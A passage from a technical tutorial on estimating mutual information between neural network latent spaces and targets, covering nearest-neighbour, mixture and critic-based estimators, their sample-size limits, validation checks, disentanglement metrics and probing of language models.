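2. Record how far those neighbours extend in F and how far they extend in Z.
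3. Count the n_F samples within that range of F, whatever their value of Z, and the n_Z samples within that range of Z, whatever their value of F.
4. Average over all samples:

$$\hat I(F;Z) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \frac1k - \big\langle \psi(n_F) + \psi(n_Z) \big\rangle$$

The result is in nats. The digamma function, ψ, is close to the natural logarithm for large counts and corrects the bias for small ones. Replacing ψ with the logarithm and converting to bits gives a contribution of log₂[kN/(n_F n_Z)] from each sample. With N = 10,000 and k = 4, independent variables typically give counts of about 200 each, so the ratio is about 1 and the contribution is about zero. If both counts are only 50, the ratio is 16 and the contribution is 4 bits.

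KSG requires a choice of k, the number of neighbours. A small k keeps the neighbourhood small, which reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. In tests on correlated Gaussians, Foresti and colleagues found an average error of 1.80 nats at k = 1 and 2.85 nats at k = 20. These averages include strongly related variables, for which KSG's upper limit also matters. Neither count can be smaller than k, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k, which is 12.7 bits for 10,000 samples and k = 1.

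Like binning, KSG depends on distances in the latent space. Multiplying one latent coordinate by 100 makes that coordinate determine which samples are neighbours. Standardising the coordinates helps, but if only one of 12 relates to F, the other 11 still largely determine the distances. Gowri and colleagues tested this with Gaussian variables that shared 1 bit through a single pair of coordinates. With up to 10,000 samples, KSG couldn't get within 0.1 bits of the true value once each variable had 13 dimensions.

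Brian Ross adapted the method in 2014 for a discrete target and a continuous Z. For each sample, one finds the distance to its kth nearest neighbour in Z among the N_f samples with the same value of F. One then counts the m samples within that distance, whatever their value of F. The estimate, again in nats, is

$$\hat I(F;Z) = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \big\langle \psi(N_f) + \psi(m) \big\rangle$$

This compares k/m, the share of nearby samples that have the same target value, with N_f/N, the share in the whole dataset. Suppose there are four equally common values and k = 3. If F and Z are independent, about 12 samples lie within the distance, and a quarter of them match, as in the whole dataset. If only six samples lie within it, half of them match, and the contribution is about 1 bit. When each target value has its own region of the latent space, m equals k, its minimum, and the estimate is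 approximately H(F), the correct value.

### Gaussian mixtures with bootstrap errors

Piras and colleagues developed GMM-MI, which fits the joint density of F and Z with a weighted sum of Gaussians. The method adds components one at a time:

1. For a given number of components, fit the mixture from several random starting points, because a single fit can stop at a poor solution.
2. Score each fit by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and calculating the likelihood of the rest.
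3. Add components until the average validation log-likelihood improves by less than a set threshold.
4. Resample the data with replacement, typically 100 times, and refit the mixture to each resample.
5. Calculate the mutual information of each fitted mixture from random draws, and report the mean and standard deviation.

The densities of F and Z alone follow from the joint mixture, so the three densities are always consistent. Fitting them separately can make them inconsistent, which can bias the result. Foresti and colleagues note that, for consistent models, averaging the fitted log₂[p(f,z)/(p(f)p(z))] over the true distribution gives the mutual information with an error no larger than the KL divergence between the true and fitted joint densities.

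For a discrete target F, Piras and colleagues fit a separate mixture to the latent values for each value of F. They then use Bayes' rule to compute p(f|z), and from that H(F|Z).

Piras and colleagues compared GMM-MI with KSG and MINE, a neural estimator described below, on three kinds of two-dimensional distribution with only 200 samples each. KSG was the fastest and mostly accurate, but it was biased in some cases, such as Gaussians with a correlation of about 0.4. MINE was slower and noisier. GMM-MI agreed well with the true values and took about a second, including its error estimate. They also used GMM-MI on latent spaces from astrophysics.

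The main tuning choice is the number of components, which the method selects automatically. The main obstacle in higher dimensions is the number of parameters. A Gaussian component with a full covariance matrix has 105 parameters for 13 variables and about 126,000 for 501. Thin, curved or sharp-edged distributions need many components even in two dimensions. The bootstrap doesn't reveal the error from using too few, because every refit can miss the same detail. A narrow bootstrap interval therefore shows that the estimate is stable across resamples, but the mixture may still describe the data poorly.

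### Learned critics

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, avoids estimating any density. It trains a network called a critic, T(f,z), to give high scores to real pairs of F and Z and low scores to mismatched pairs, which combine F from one sample with Z from another. For any critic,

$$I(F;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

where the information is in nats. The two sides are equal when T is ln[p(f,z)/(p(f)p(z))], up to a constant. The critic's size, learning rate and training time are the tuning choices.

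The average of e^T is hard to estimate when F and Z share a lot of information. For the ideal critic, with its constant set to zero, e^T is the density ratio r = p(f,z)/(p(f)p(z)), which averages 1 over mismatched pairs. The average of r² over mismatched pairs equals the average of r over real pairs, which is at least 2^I, where I is the mutual information in bits. The variance of r over mismatched pairs is therefore at least 2^I − 1. Estimating the average to within 10% takes at least about 100,000 independent mismatched pairs at 10 bits, and about 100 million at 20 bits.

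A sample of mismatched pairs usually misses the rare ones with very high scores. The average is then too low, and subtracting its logarithm makes the estimated information too high. The formula is a lower bound when the averages are exact, but an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true information. A variant called SMILE limits the range of the scores in the second term, which reduces the variance but adds bias.

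InfoNCE, another critic-based method, has much lower variance but a strict cap. It takes a batch of B real pairs and, for each latent vector, compares the score of its own target value with the scores of all B target values in the batch:

$$\hat I_{\text{NCE}} = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log_2\frac{e^{T(f_i,z_i)}}{\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{T(f_j,z_i)}}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction can't exceed B and the estimate can't exceed log₂ B. For a batch of 128, the cap is 7 bits. A critic that always picks the right target value reaches 7 bits whether the true information is 8 bits or 80. Doubling the batch raises the cap by only 1 bit and quadruples the number of scores to compute.

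Estimators that train a neural critic, such as MINE and InfoNCE, are somewhat less affected by irrelevant dimensions than KSG is. When Gowri and colleagues tested variables with only one related pair of coordinates, MINE failed once each variable had 25 dimensions, and InfoNCE failed once each had 37.

### The log N limit and targets with few values

The caps on these estimators reflect a more general problem. An estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution can need exponentially more samples as the mutual information grows, even when the latent space has only one dimension. Foresti and colleagues give an example in which a latent value Z is uniform between 0 and 1, and a target F records which of n equal bins contains Z. The mutual information is log₂ n bits, but N samples can reveal at most N different bins, so such an estimator has no basis for reporting more than log₂ N bits.

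In a related result, McAllester and Stratos proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound on shared information can't grow faster than the order of log N, where N is the number of samples. The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose F and Z are equal and take M equally likely values, so they share log₂ M bits. If M is 50N², the chance that any value repeats among N samples is about 1%. Without repeats, the sample looks like one from a continuous variable, for which the shared information would be infinite. A bound valid in both cases can't exceed log₂(50N²), which is about 32 bits for 10,000 samples. Ten times as many samples would add fewer than 7 bits.

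Assumptions about the distribution can avoid the limit. If F and Z are jointly Gaussian, for example, their correlations determine the mutual information, however large it is. But large estimates are sensitive to small errors in the correlations. At a correlation of 0.999, an error of 0.0001 changes the estimate by about 0.07 bits, and this sensitivity roughly quadruples with each further bit of mutual information.

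These caps matter little for a discrete target with few values. The mutual information can't exceed log₂ K bits for K values, so a part-of-speech label with 16 values can share at most 4 bits with any latent space, well below the InfoNCE cap of 7 bits for a batch of 128. If Z determines F and the 16 values are equally common, the best critic gives an estimate of about 3.9 bits at that batch size, slightly less than 4 because some mismatched pairs in the batch have the right part of speech.

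MINE's variance problem also shrinks when the target is discrete. The density ratio is then p(f|z)/p(f), which is at most 1/p(f). The average of 1/p(f) over the K target values, weighted by p(f), is K, so the variance of the ratio over mismatched pairs is at most K − 1. For 16 parts of speech, the variance is at most 15, however informative Z is.

A high-dimensional Z still causes difficulty when the target has few values. The coin in the histogram table had only two values and still appeared fully encoded. A rare event can also make even a modest amount of information hard to measure. Suppose F and Z are both in a common state 99% of the time, and otherwise share one of 1,000 equally likely values. Their mutual information is only 0.18 bits, but most of this average comes from the 1% of samples outside the common state, which contribute 16.6 bits each. With 1,000 samples, the standard error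 is 0.05 bits even if we know every probability exactly.

### Which estimator works where

In their July 2026 benchmark, Foresti and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour estimators, critic-based estimators and MINDE, a method based on diffusion models, and found that none was best in every case. MINDE trains a network to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other, and calculates the mutual information from the difference between the two results.

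For distributions with one to three dimensions per variable, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics, especially when the true information was high, and needed much less computation. Critics were usable with about 500 samples when the information was low. When it was high, their estimates levelled off, and more data hardly helped. The average error of one InfoNCE critic on one-dimensional variables was 1.09 nats with 2,000 samples and 1.07 with 10,000.

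MINDE did best when both the dimension and the information were high. With 100,000 samples of 64-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 128 nats, it recovered about 100 nats, far above a log N limit of 11.5 nats. It recovered only about 50 nats after each coordinate was stretched into a uniform distribution. Because the stretching is reversible, it leaves the true information unchanged, so the loss comes entirely from the shapes of the individual distributions.

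Foresti and colleagues also built tests from images. They chose pairs of images whose classes had a known statistical relation, which fixed the true information at between 0 and 3.3 bits. For photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, they measured the information between vectors from a trained image network. For handwritten digits from MNIST, they used the raw pixels. The largest errors, converted to bits, were:

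| Estimator | CIFAR-10, 16 numbers per image | CIFAR-10, 512 numbers per image | MNIST, 784 pixels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.01 | too slow | too slow |
| WKL, another nearest-neighbour method | 3.3 | too slow | too slow |
| MINE | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| InfoNCE | 0.04 | 0.04 | too slow |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.33 | unstable | 0.74 |
| MINDE, joint version | 9.4 | unstable | unstable |

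KSG was almost exact on the 16-number vectors, although that is more dimensions than it could handle in Gowri and colleagues' test. The difference is probably in the data. The image network had already separated the classes, so most of the 16 numbers helped to identify them, whereas the Gaussian test had one useful coordinate among many irrelevant ones. WKL, which also uses nearest neighbours, returned zero at every level of information. The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't determine whether an estimator will work.

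### The dimension of the shared structure

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the structure that two variables share, not on the number of coordinates used to represent it. They tested this with pairs of Gaussian coordinates that shared 4 bits in total. Two fixed random networks, one for each variable, then turned these coordinates into vectors of 500 numbers.

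With ten shared dimensions, InfoNCE came close to the true 4 bits with a few hundred samples, fewer than the number of coordinates. With 100 shared dimensions, it recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, it remained far below 4 bits. Spreading the same 4 bits over more dimensions weakens the correlation in each pair, from 0.65 with ten dimensions to 0.23 with 100 and 0.11 with 500.

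In a simplified Gaussian model, the number of samples needed to detect the relation grows as d²/I, where d is the number of shared dimensions and I is the mutual information. One factor of d arises because chance correlations can appear in more directions as d increases, and the other because each direction carries less of the signal. That number is the threshold for detecting any information, and an accurate estimate needs more samples. The formula also leaves out the additional samples needed to learn a nonlinear relation.

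Their procedure for real data adds two safeguards to a critic:

1. Train the critic while tracking its estimate on held-out samples. Stop at the point where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the training estimate at that point.
2. Divide the data into γ equal parts, for every γ from 1 to 10, and repeat the estimate on each part.
3. Increase the number of dimensions in the critic until the estimate stops rising.
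4. Plot the average estimate against γ. If the relation is close to a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to infinite data. If it is curved, drop the largest values of γ and try again, or report that no reliable estimate is possible.

The extrapolation works because the bias of many estimators is proportional to 1/N when N is large, so dividing the data into γ parts multiplies the bias by γ. For the unrelated coin from the histogram table, the extrapolation works with two latent coordinates but fails with three. With two coordinates, the estimates for γ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.13 bits, and a line through the first two points reaches zero at γ = 0. With three, the estimates are 0.56, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.86 bits. These level off as γ increases, and a line through the first two points still gives 0.38 bits at γ = 0.

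On the benchmark with 500 coordinates and ten shared dimensions, the procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits from 16,384. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. The conditional version of MINDE gave 131 bits from the 16,384 samples. On noisy images of handwritten digits, where the true value was about 3.3 bits, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

These are good results, but the 16,384-sample interval misses the true value by three times its stated error. Some other inaccurate estimates also passed the curvature test. On two datasets that twist Gaussian variables into spirals, a small critic gave estimates of about 1.0 and 0.9 bits, with stated errors of 0.06 bits, when the true value was 1.5 bits. A larger critic came close to the true value on both. A straight line therefore shows that the bias from sample size is under control, but a critic that is too simple can be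 wrong by the same amount at every sample size.

Recording the training estimate also means that the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Abdelaleem and colleagues defend this choice by noting that the held-out estimate was consistently too low in their tests and that their final results never significantly exceeded the true values. Their argument depends on the critic being close to the ideal one.

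### Compression before estimation

If only a few dimensions matter, one can compress the data first and then use an estimator that works well in low dimensions. Gowri and colleagues trained two networks to compress X and Y into eight numbers each, with both X and Y reconstructed from each code. They then applied the KSG estimator to the codes of held-out samples, so that overfitting would not create spurious information.

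With 2,000 samples of Gaussian data, KSG, MINE and InfoNCE failed almost completely beyond 100 dimensions per variable. Estimates made from compressed codes of the variables remained stable up to 5,000 dimensions when the variables shared only a few dimensions, but became less accurate as that number grew. By the data-processing inequality, the codes can't share more information than the original variables, so any shared information lost in compression lowers the estimate.

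Gowri and colleagues recognised that compressing two variables independently can discard what they share, a serious flaw in ordinary autoencoders, which keep whatever best reconstructs each variable. To address this, they made each code predict the other variable. Abdelaleem and colleagues object that the approach still has this flaw, but its test results are a stronger reason for doubt. On the 4-bit benchmark with ten shared dimensions, it estimated 0.65 bits from 256 samples and 1.6 from 16,384. The codes' eight numbers may be too few for ten dimensions, but losing two of ten equal pairs should lower the estimate by only about 0.8 bits. Training on squared error, which suits Gaussian relations, may explain some of the remaining shortfall.

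Measuring how much information Z carries about a known target variable F is easier, because F rarely needs compressing. A researcher can train a network on half the data to predict F from Z, then apply KSG, or Ross's version for a discrete F, to F and the network's predictions on the other half. The predictions can't carry more information about F than Z does, but the nearest-neighbour estimate can still be too high.

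### Task-relevant dimension

One can also estimate the number of dimensions to keep. *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) defines the task-relevant dimension of two variables as the smallest number of coordinates per variable that preserves their mutual information. One can look for it by widening the codes inside a critic until the estimated information stops rising.

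The standard critic for InfoNCE compresses each variable into a vector and takes the dot product of the two vectors. Gulati and colleagues show that this design overestimates the number of dimensions the variables share. For Gaussian variables with four shared dimensions, the estimate levelled off at five. The ideal critic for Gaussian data contains squares of the coordinates as well as their products, and the vectors need extra dimensions to represent the squares. The overestimate was much larger for eight clusters arranged in a circle, which have one shared dimension. Replacing the dot product with a small neural network gave the correct dimension in both cases.

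They also found a way to avoid training a critic at every width. One trains a single critic with wide codes and calculates the singular values σᵢ of the covariance between the two codes. These measure how strongly the codes vary together along each independent direction. The effective dimension is then

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If there are only four values and they are equal, the result is exactly 4. On videos of pendulums, with past frames as one variable and future frames as the other, the method gave about 2 for a single pendulum and 4 for a double one, which match the total number of angles and angular velocities that determine each pendulum's motion.

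The task-relevant dimension of a latent space Z depends on the target F as well as on Z. If F is a single number, one or two dimensions of Z may be enough, for example one for the best prediction of F and one for the uncertainty of that prediction. Estimation with a 12-dimensional latent space may then take far fewer samples than its size suggests, although some of the data must be used to find the relevant dimensions.

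### Checking an estimate

Since no estimator is reliable everywhere, the researcher should test the chosen one under the conditions in which it will be used:

1. **Known Gaussians.** Generate Gaussian data with the same number of samples and latent dimensions as the real data, and with several known levels of information, including zero. The formula ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) gives the correct answer for a single target. Repeat the test with a reversible distortion, such as cubing every coordinate, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.
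2. **Shuffled targets.** Shuffle F among the samples at least 99 times and repeat the estimate. The average shows how much information the estimator reports when there is none. If the real estimate exceeds all 99 shuffled ones, the chance of this happening with an unrelated target is 1%.
3. **Subsampling.** Repeat the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller parts of the data. A steady value is a good sign, a straight line allows extrapolation, and a curve means that the sample is too small for this estimator.
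4. **A second estimator.** Choose one with a different typical failure. KSG and a critic are a better pair than two critics of the same design. For a discrete target, the log loss of a probe is a natural comparison.

Information may be easier to estimate on Gaussian data than on the real latent space. A stricter version of the first check keeps the real latent vectors and creates an artificial target, F′ = w·Z + ε, where w is a vector of fixed weights and ε is Gaussian noise of known width. The true information between Z and F′ is h(F′) − h(ε). The noise entropy h(ε) is known, and h(F′) is easy to estimate even when Z has hundreds of dimensions, because F′ is a single variable.

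Hits from the same particle can distort a KSG estimate in the same way as they distort a probe's results, but KSG has no separate test set, so a train-test split can't keep them apart. Keeping one hit per particle avoids the problem but makes the sample smaller.

Disagreements between two estimators are often due to their caps. In a test by Abdelaleem and colleagues where the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near its 7-bit cap, while SMILE rose well above 8 bits as the sample grew. Averaging the two estimates would have hidden both errors. A larger batch would raise the InfoNCE cap, and testing SMILE on Gaussians with 8 bits of information would show whether it overestimates at that level. If the disagreement remains, the researcher should report both values and the check results, or conclude that the sample is too small to measure the information.

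## Single coordinates, the whole latent space and correlated variables

The scores so far describe the latent space as a whole. Someone studying the tracking network's 12 numbers can use the same methods to score each number separately, to find out which of them carries the angle of a hit. But the sum of the separate scores can be smaller or larger than the score for the whole space.

### Synergy and redundancy

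Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent fair bits, and let F be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. This is the earlier parity example with two bits instead of four. Z₁ and Z₂ each give 0 bits of information about F on their own, but together they determine F and so give 1 bit. This is an example of synergy, which is information that a probe can extract only by reading several coordinates together.

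Now let Z₁ and Z₂ both be copies of a fair bit F. Each gives 1 bit of information about F, so their scores sum to 2 bits. But together they still give only 1 bit, which is the entropy of F, because the second copy repeats the information in the first. This overlap is called redundancy.

Subtracting the sum of the separate scores from the joint score gives +1 bit for the exclusive-or and −1 bit for the copies. A difference of zero doesn't rule out either effect, because they can cancel. For example, F could be the pair (A⊕B, C), where A, B and C are independent fair bits and ⊕ means exclusive-or. If one coordinate encodes both A and C and another encodes both B and C, each gives 1 bit about F by revealing C, and together they give 2 bits. The difference is zero, even though there is one bit of redundancy from C and one bit of synergy from A⊕B.

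Physical variables can produce such overlaps. Suppose a network stores the angle of a hit as a cosine and a sine, which avoids the jump from 360° back to 0°. If the target is the angle sorted into 64 equal and equally likely sectors, its entropy is 6 bits. The cosine or the sine alone narrows the angle to two possible sectors, so each gives 5 bits. Their scores add up to 10 bits, although the two together give only 6.

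### The chain rule over coordinates

The chain rule for mutual information gives a sum that always works. It adds the coordinates one at a time and credits each with the information it adds to the earlier ones:

$$I(F;Z_1,\dots,Z_d) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} I(F;Z_j\,|\,Z_1,\dots,Z_{j-1})$$

The total is the same in any order, but the number of bits credited to each coordinate can change. Whichever of the cosine and sine comes first gets 5 bits, and the other gets 1. With two copies of F, the first coordinate gets the whole bit, while with the exclusive-or, the second does.

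Averaging over all orders removes this dependence. However, each coordinate then gets half a bit in both the copies case and the exclusive-or case, so the average doesn't show whether a probe needs both coordinates or just one.

The whole latent space gives at least as much information about F as its best single coordinate, by the data-processing inequality. If the coordinates are independent of each other, the whole space also gives at least the sum of the information each one gives separately, because I(F;Z₂|Z₁) is then at least I(F;Z₂).

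### The table of coordinates and targets

When there are several targets, researchers usually put the scores in a table with a row for each target and a column for each coordinate. Several measures that summarise this table come from research on disentanglement, which aims to train networks in which each coordinate corresponds to one property of the input, such as an object's colour or size.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each target, it takes the two coordinates with the highest scores, subtracts the second score from the first and divides by the target's entropy. With K targets,

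$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(F_k;Z_{\text{best}}) - I(F_k;Z_{\text{second}})}{H(F_k)}$$

MIG is higher when a latent space encodes each target in a single coordinate, a property called compactness. A related property, modularity, means that each coordinate carries information about only one target.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced DCI, which scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It trains a model, often a random forest, to predict each target from all the coordinates, and records how important each coordinate was. For one coordinate, let p be the shares of its importance across the K targets. Its disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of p, with logarithms in base K. A coordinate that matters for only one target scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of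 them scores 0. The completeness score applies the same calculation to each target, using the shares of importance across the coordinates. The informativeness score measures how well the models predict the targets. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) later added scores for ease of extraction and for the size of the latent space.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC, which consists of three scores. InfoM measures modularity, using a table of uncertainty coefficients, U_ij = I(F_i;Z_j)/H(F_i). For d coordinates,

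$$\text{InfoM} = \frac{\displaystyle \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\max_i U_{ij}}{\sum_i U_{ij}} - \frac1K}{\displaystyle 1 - \frac1K}$$

InfoC measures compactness by applying the same formula to rows. InfoE measures explicitness as the information about each target that a linear probe can use from the whole latent space, divided by the target's entropy. For a continuous target, this score equals R².

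Suppose the targets are two independent fair bits, A and B. Each latent space below determines both bits completely:

| Latent space | MIG | InfoM |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in separate coordinates | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of A, one of B | 0.5 | 1 |
| One coordinate with a value for each combination of A and B, and one constant coordinate | 1 | 0 |
| A and A⊕B | 0.5 | undefined |

MIG penalises the extra copy of A but misses the coordinate that mixes both targets, while InfoM penalises the mixed coordinate but misses the extra copy. In the last row, A⊕B carries no information about either bit on its own, so its column in the table contains only zeros and InfoM divides zero by zero. DCI can detect this kind of synergy because its models use all the coordinates together. Hsu and colleagues object that this makes DCI slow and sensitive to settings such as the depth of the trees.

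If there are more informative coordinates than targets, perfect modularity and perfect compactness can't coexist, because if each coordinate serves only one target, at least two must share a target. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, argue against requiring compactness, partly because forcing it can make a latent space less useful. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) also considers modularity more important in practice. The angle supports this view, since storing it as a cosine and a sine is sensible, but the two coordinates score equally and the angle therefore contributes zero to MIG.

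A MIG near zero can also mean that the latent space holds almost no information. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows that the gap vanishes when heavy regularisation removes almost all information from the coordinates. Reporting the information in the whole latent space alongside MIG is therefore useful.

Problems with the estimator also affect the table. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calculates MIG from 10,000 points by dividing each coordinate into 20 bins. Hsu and colleagues found that such scores were very sensitive to the choice of bins, and used a nearest-neighbour estimator for continuous coordinates.

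### Rotating the latent space

Suppose two independent Gaussian targets, F₁ and F₂, each have a correlation of 0.8 with their own latent coordinate, and the two coordinates are independent with equal variance. If we rotate the latent space by an angle θ, the new first coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 cos θ with F₁ and 0.8 sin θ with F₂ (ignoring signs), and the new second coordinate has these two values swapped.

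| Rotation | First coordinate and F₁ (bits) | First coordinate and F₂ (bits) | Gap (bits) | InfoM | Whole space and F₁ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 15° | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 30° | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 45° | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 |

The last column is constant because a rotation is reversible. InfoE also stays at 0.64, because a linear probe can undo the rotation. At 45°, MIG, InfoM, InfoC and DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores are all zero. A rotation by 90° only swaps the coordinates, so it restores the original scores.

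The rotated coordinates are still independent Gaussians, so a training method that requires only independent coordinates does not favor any particular angle. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, illustrate the same freedom in choosing coordinates with three models of one simple distribution. The models are equally accurate, but their coordinates divide the distribution in very different ways.

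In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, modularity and explicitness also varied separately. On Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images, an ordinary autoencoder had an explicitness of 0.98 but a modularity of 0.41. An autoencoder that restricted each coordinate to ten learned values raised modularity to 0.95, with explicitness at 0.99. The targets were easy to extract from both latent spaces, but only the second came close to encoding one target per coordinate. On MPI3D, which contains images of a robotic device, the same restriction raised modularity from 0.37 to 0.61 but lowered explicitness from 0.72 to 0.63.

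Separate training runs can also divide the same information differently among coordinates. In *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024) compared coordinates across 50 ten-coordinate networks trained on images of simple shapes. With weak regularisation, the division varied from run to run, except for a group of coordinates that held the shape's size. With stronger regularisation, many networks had separate coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and size. On other image sets, whole latent spaces from different runs held largely the same information. For one set of car images, this agreement was trivial because most networks could tell all the images apart.

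Murphy and colleagues also found coordinates that consistently mixed part of a car's identity with part of the camera angle. MIG, DCI and InfoMEC would give such coordinates low disentanglement scores and would not show that many networks had learned the same mixtures.

### Selecting subsets of dimensions

For a latent space with hundreds of coordinates, one can instead look for a small subset that predicts F well. There are too many subsets to test them all, so *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) uses a greedy search. The search picks the coordinate that best predicts F on its own, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction, which amounts to applying the chain rule in an order chosen from the data.

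With an ordinary neural probe, each step would require training a new probe for every remaining coordinate. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates would take about 38,000 probes for a single target. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe that needs training only once:

1. For each value of F, fit a Gaussian to the latent vectors with that value, using all the coordinates.
2. To test a subset, delete the other coordinates from each mean and covariance matrix. The result is the correct Gaussian for the subset.
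3. Use Bayes' rule to turn these densities into probabilities for F.
4. Choose coordinates by their log-likelihood on validation data, and calculate the final score on test data.

One study probed BERT and fastText for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. On average, about 35 coordinates were enough to capture most of the information the probe could find in BERT, compared with about ten for fastText. With only two coordinates, the average uncertainty coefficient was 0.306 for fastText, about twice that of BERT. With 50, the difference between the two was only 0.053.

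For Latin, the probe's average accuracy was just over 65%, but the estimated information was close to zero, because always guessing the most common value would have been right 65% of the time.

Adding a coordinate can't reduce the true information, but it sometimes reduced these estimates because of overfitting and because the latent vectors weren't Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the highest estimate for any subset of the chosen coordinates.

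A greedy search handles redundancy well, since a second copy of a chosen coordinate adds no information. It handles synergy less well. In the exclusive-or example, neither coordinate is informative until the other is in the subset, so the search has no basis for picking either. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) trains a probe that treats the subset as an unknown variable. The paper found that the most informative coordinates overlap strongly across languages, especially for number and gender.

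The size of the subset depends on both the information and the axes. For a target with two values, a linear probe uses only one weighted sum of the coordinates. If we rotated the latent space so that this sum became an axis, the probe would do as well with that one coordinate as with all 768. The figure of 35 therefore describes how BERT's information lines up with its axes.

### Correlated targets

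Separate scores can also mislead when the targets are related. Let F₁ and F₂ be fair binary variables that agree 90% of the time, and let Z be an exact copy of F₁. Z gives 1 bit of information about F₁ and 0.53 bits about F₂, as in the earlier example of a coin that Z matches nine times in ten. A researcher who tested only F₂ might conclude that the network had learned to represent it.

The conditional mutual information I(F₂;Z|F₁) avoids this mistake. It equals H(F₂|F₁) minus H(F₂|F₁,Z), which is zero here because both terms are 0.469 bits. Swapping F₁ and F₂ gives I(F₁;Z|F₂) = 0.469 bits, because F₂ leaves that much uncertainty about F₁ and Z removes all of it. Only F₁ has a nonzero conditional score, which is correct because Z copies F₁.

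To estimate the conditional information:

1. Train one probe to predict F₂ from F₁ alone. If both are discrete with few values, counting is enough.
2. Train another probe to predict F₂ from F₁ and Z together.
3. Subtract the second probe's test loss from that of the first.

As with other differences between two losses, a weak second probe lowers the result and a weak first probe raises it.

Sorting a continuous F₁ into broad groups doesn't control for it properly. Suppose F₁ and F₂ are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and Z copies F₁. Within the upper half of F₁'s values, the correlation between Z and F₂ is still 0.78, so Z would appear to add information about F₂. The probes should receive the exact value of F₁ instead.

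Errors in the recorded values of F₁ cause the same problem. If 10% of the binary labels for F₁ are wrong at random, conditioning on those labels leaves 0.21 bits of apparent information about F₂, although the true value is still zero.

Conditioning can also increase a score. If F₁ and F₂ are independent fair bits and Z is their exclusive-or, Z by itself gives 0 bits about F₂, but it gives 1 bit once F₁ is known. Reporting both the ordinary and the conditional score distinguishes this synergy from information that Z provides by itself.

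### Balanced and intervened data

Another option is to balance the data so that the targets no longer predict each other. In the example with 90% agreement, a researcher can give the four combinations of F₁ and F₂ equal weight in both training and testing. A copy of F₁ then gives 0 bits about F₂. Balancing relies on the few inputs where the targets disagree, so 10,000 weighted inputs give about as much precision as 3,600 unweighted ones.

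Balancing F₁ and F₂ doesn't control for other variables, so Z may still predict F₂ through a third one.

With a simulator, a researcher can change F₂ while keeping everything else about the input the same, and check whether Z changes. Editing real inputs can also work if the edit changes only the intended variable. These interventions control for unrecorded variables, which balancing can't do.

Neither method changes what the network learned from its own training data. Chen and colleagues trained networks on sets of face images with different distributions of head angles. Overall, the networks were less likely to learn disentangled coordinates when the sampling favoured some combinations of angles.

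If two targets determine each other, no analysis of the existing data can separate them. When F₁ determines F₂, H(F₂|F₁) is zero, so the conditional information is zero for every latent space. For example, in a uniform magnetic field of fixed strength, a particle's momentum perpendicular to the field and the radius of its path determine each other for a given size of charge. Finding out which one the network encodes requires data from different field strengths.

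### Nuisance variables in concept probes

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested how much correlated training data affects probes for language models. Each probe turned a hidden state into a single score for a target, such as whether a restaurant review praised the service. Klein then measured how much the score depended on a nuisance variable, such as the review's opinion of the food.

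The usual measure of such a probe is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC can be perfect even when the probe's score also depends on a nuisance variable. For example, let T be the target and N the nuisance, both 0 or 1, and suppose the probe outputs T + 0.5N. Positive texts score 1 or 1.5 and negative ones score 0 or 0.5, so the AUROC is 1.

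Klein studied four pairs of target and nuisance in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 70 standard linear probes for each combination. The target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training texts. To test the probes, Klein used edits meant to change only the nuisance, such as swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models checked these edits. Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

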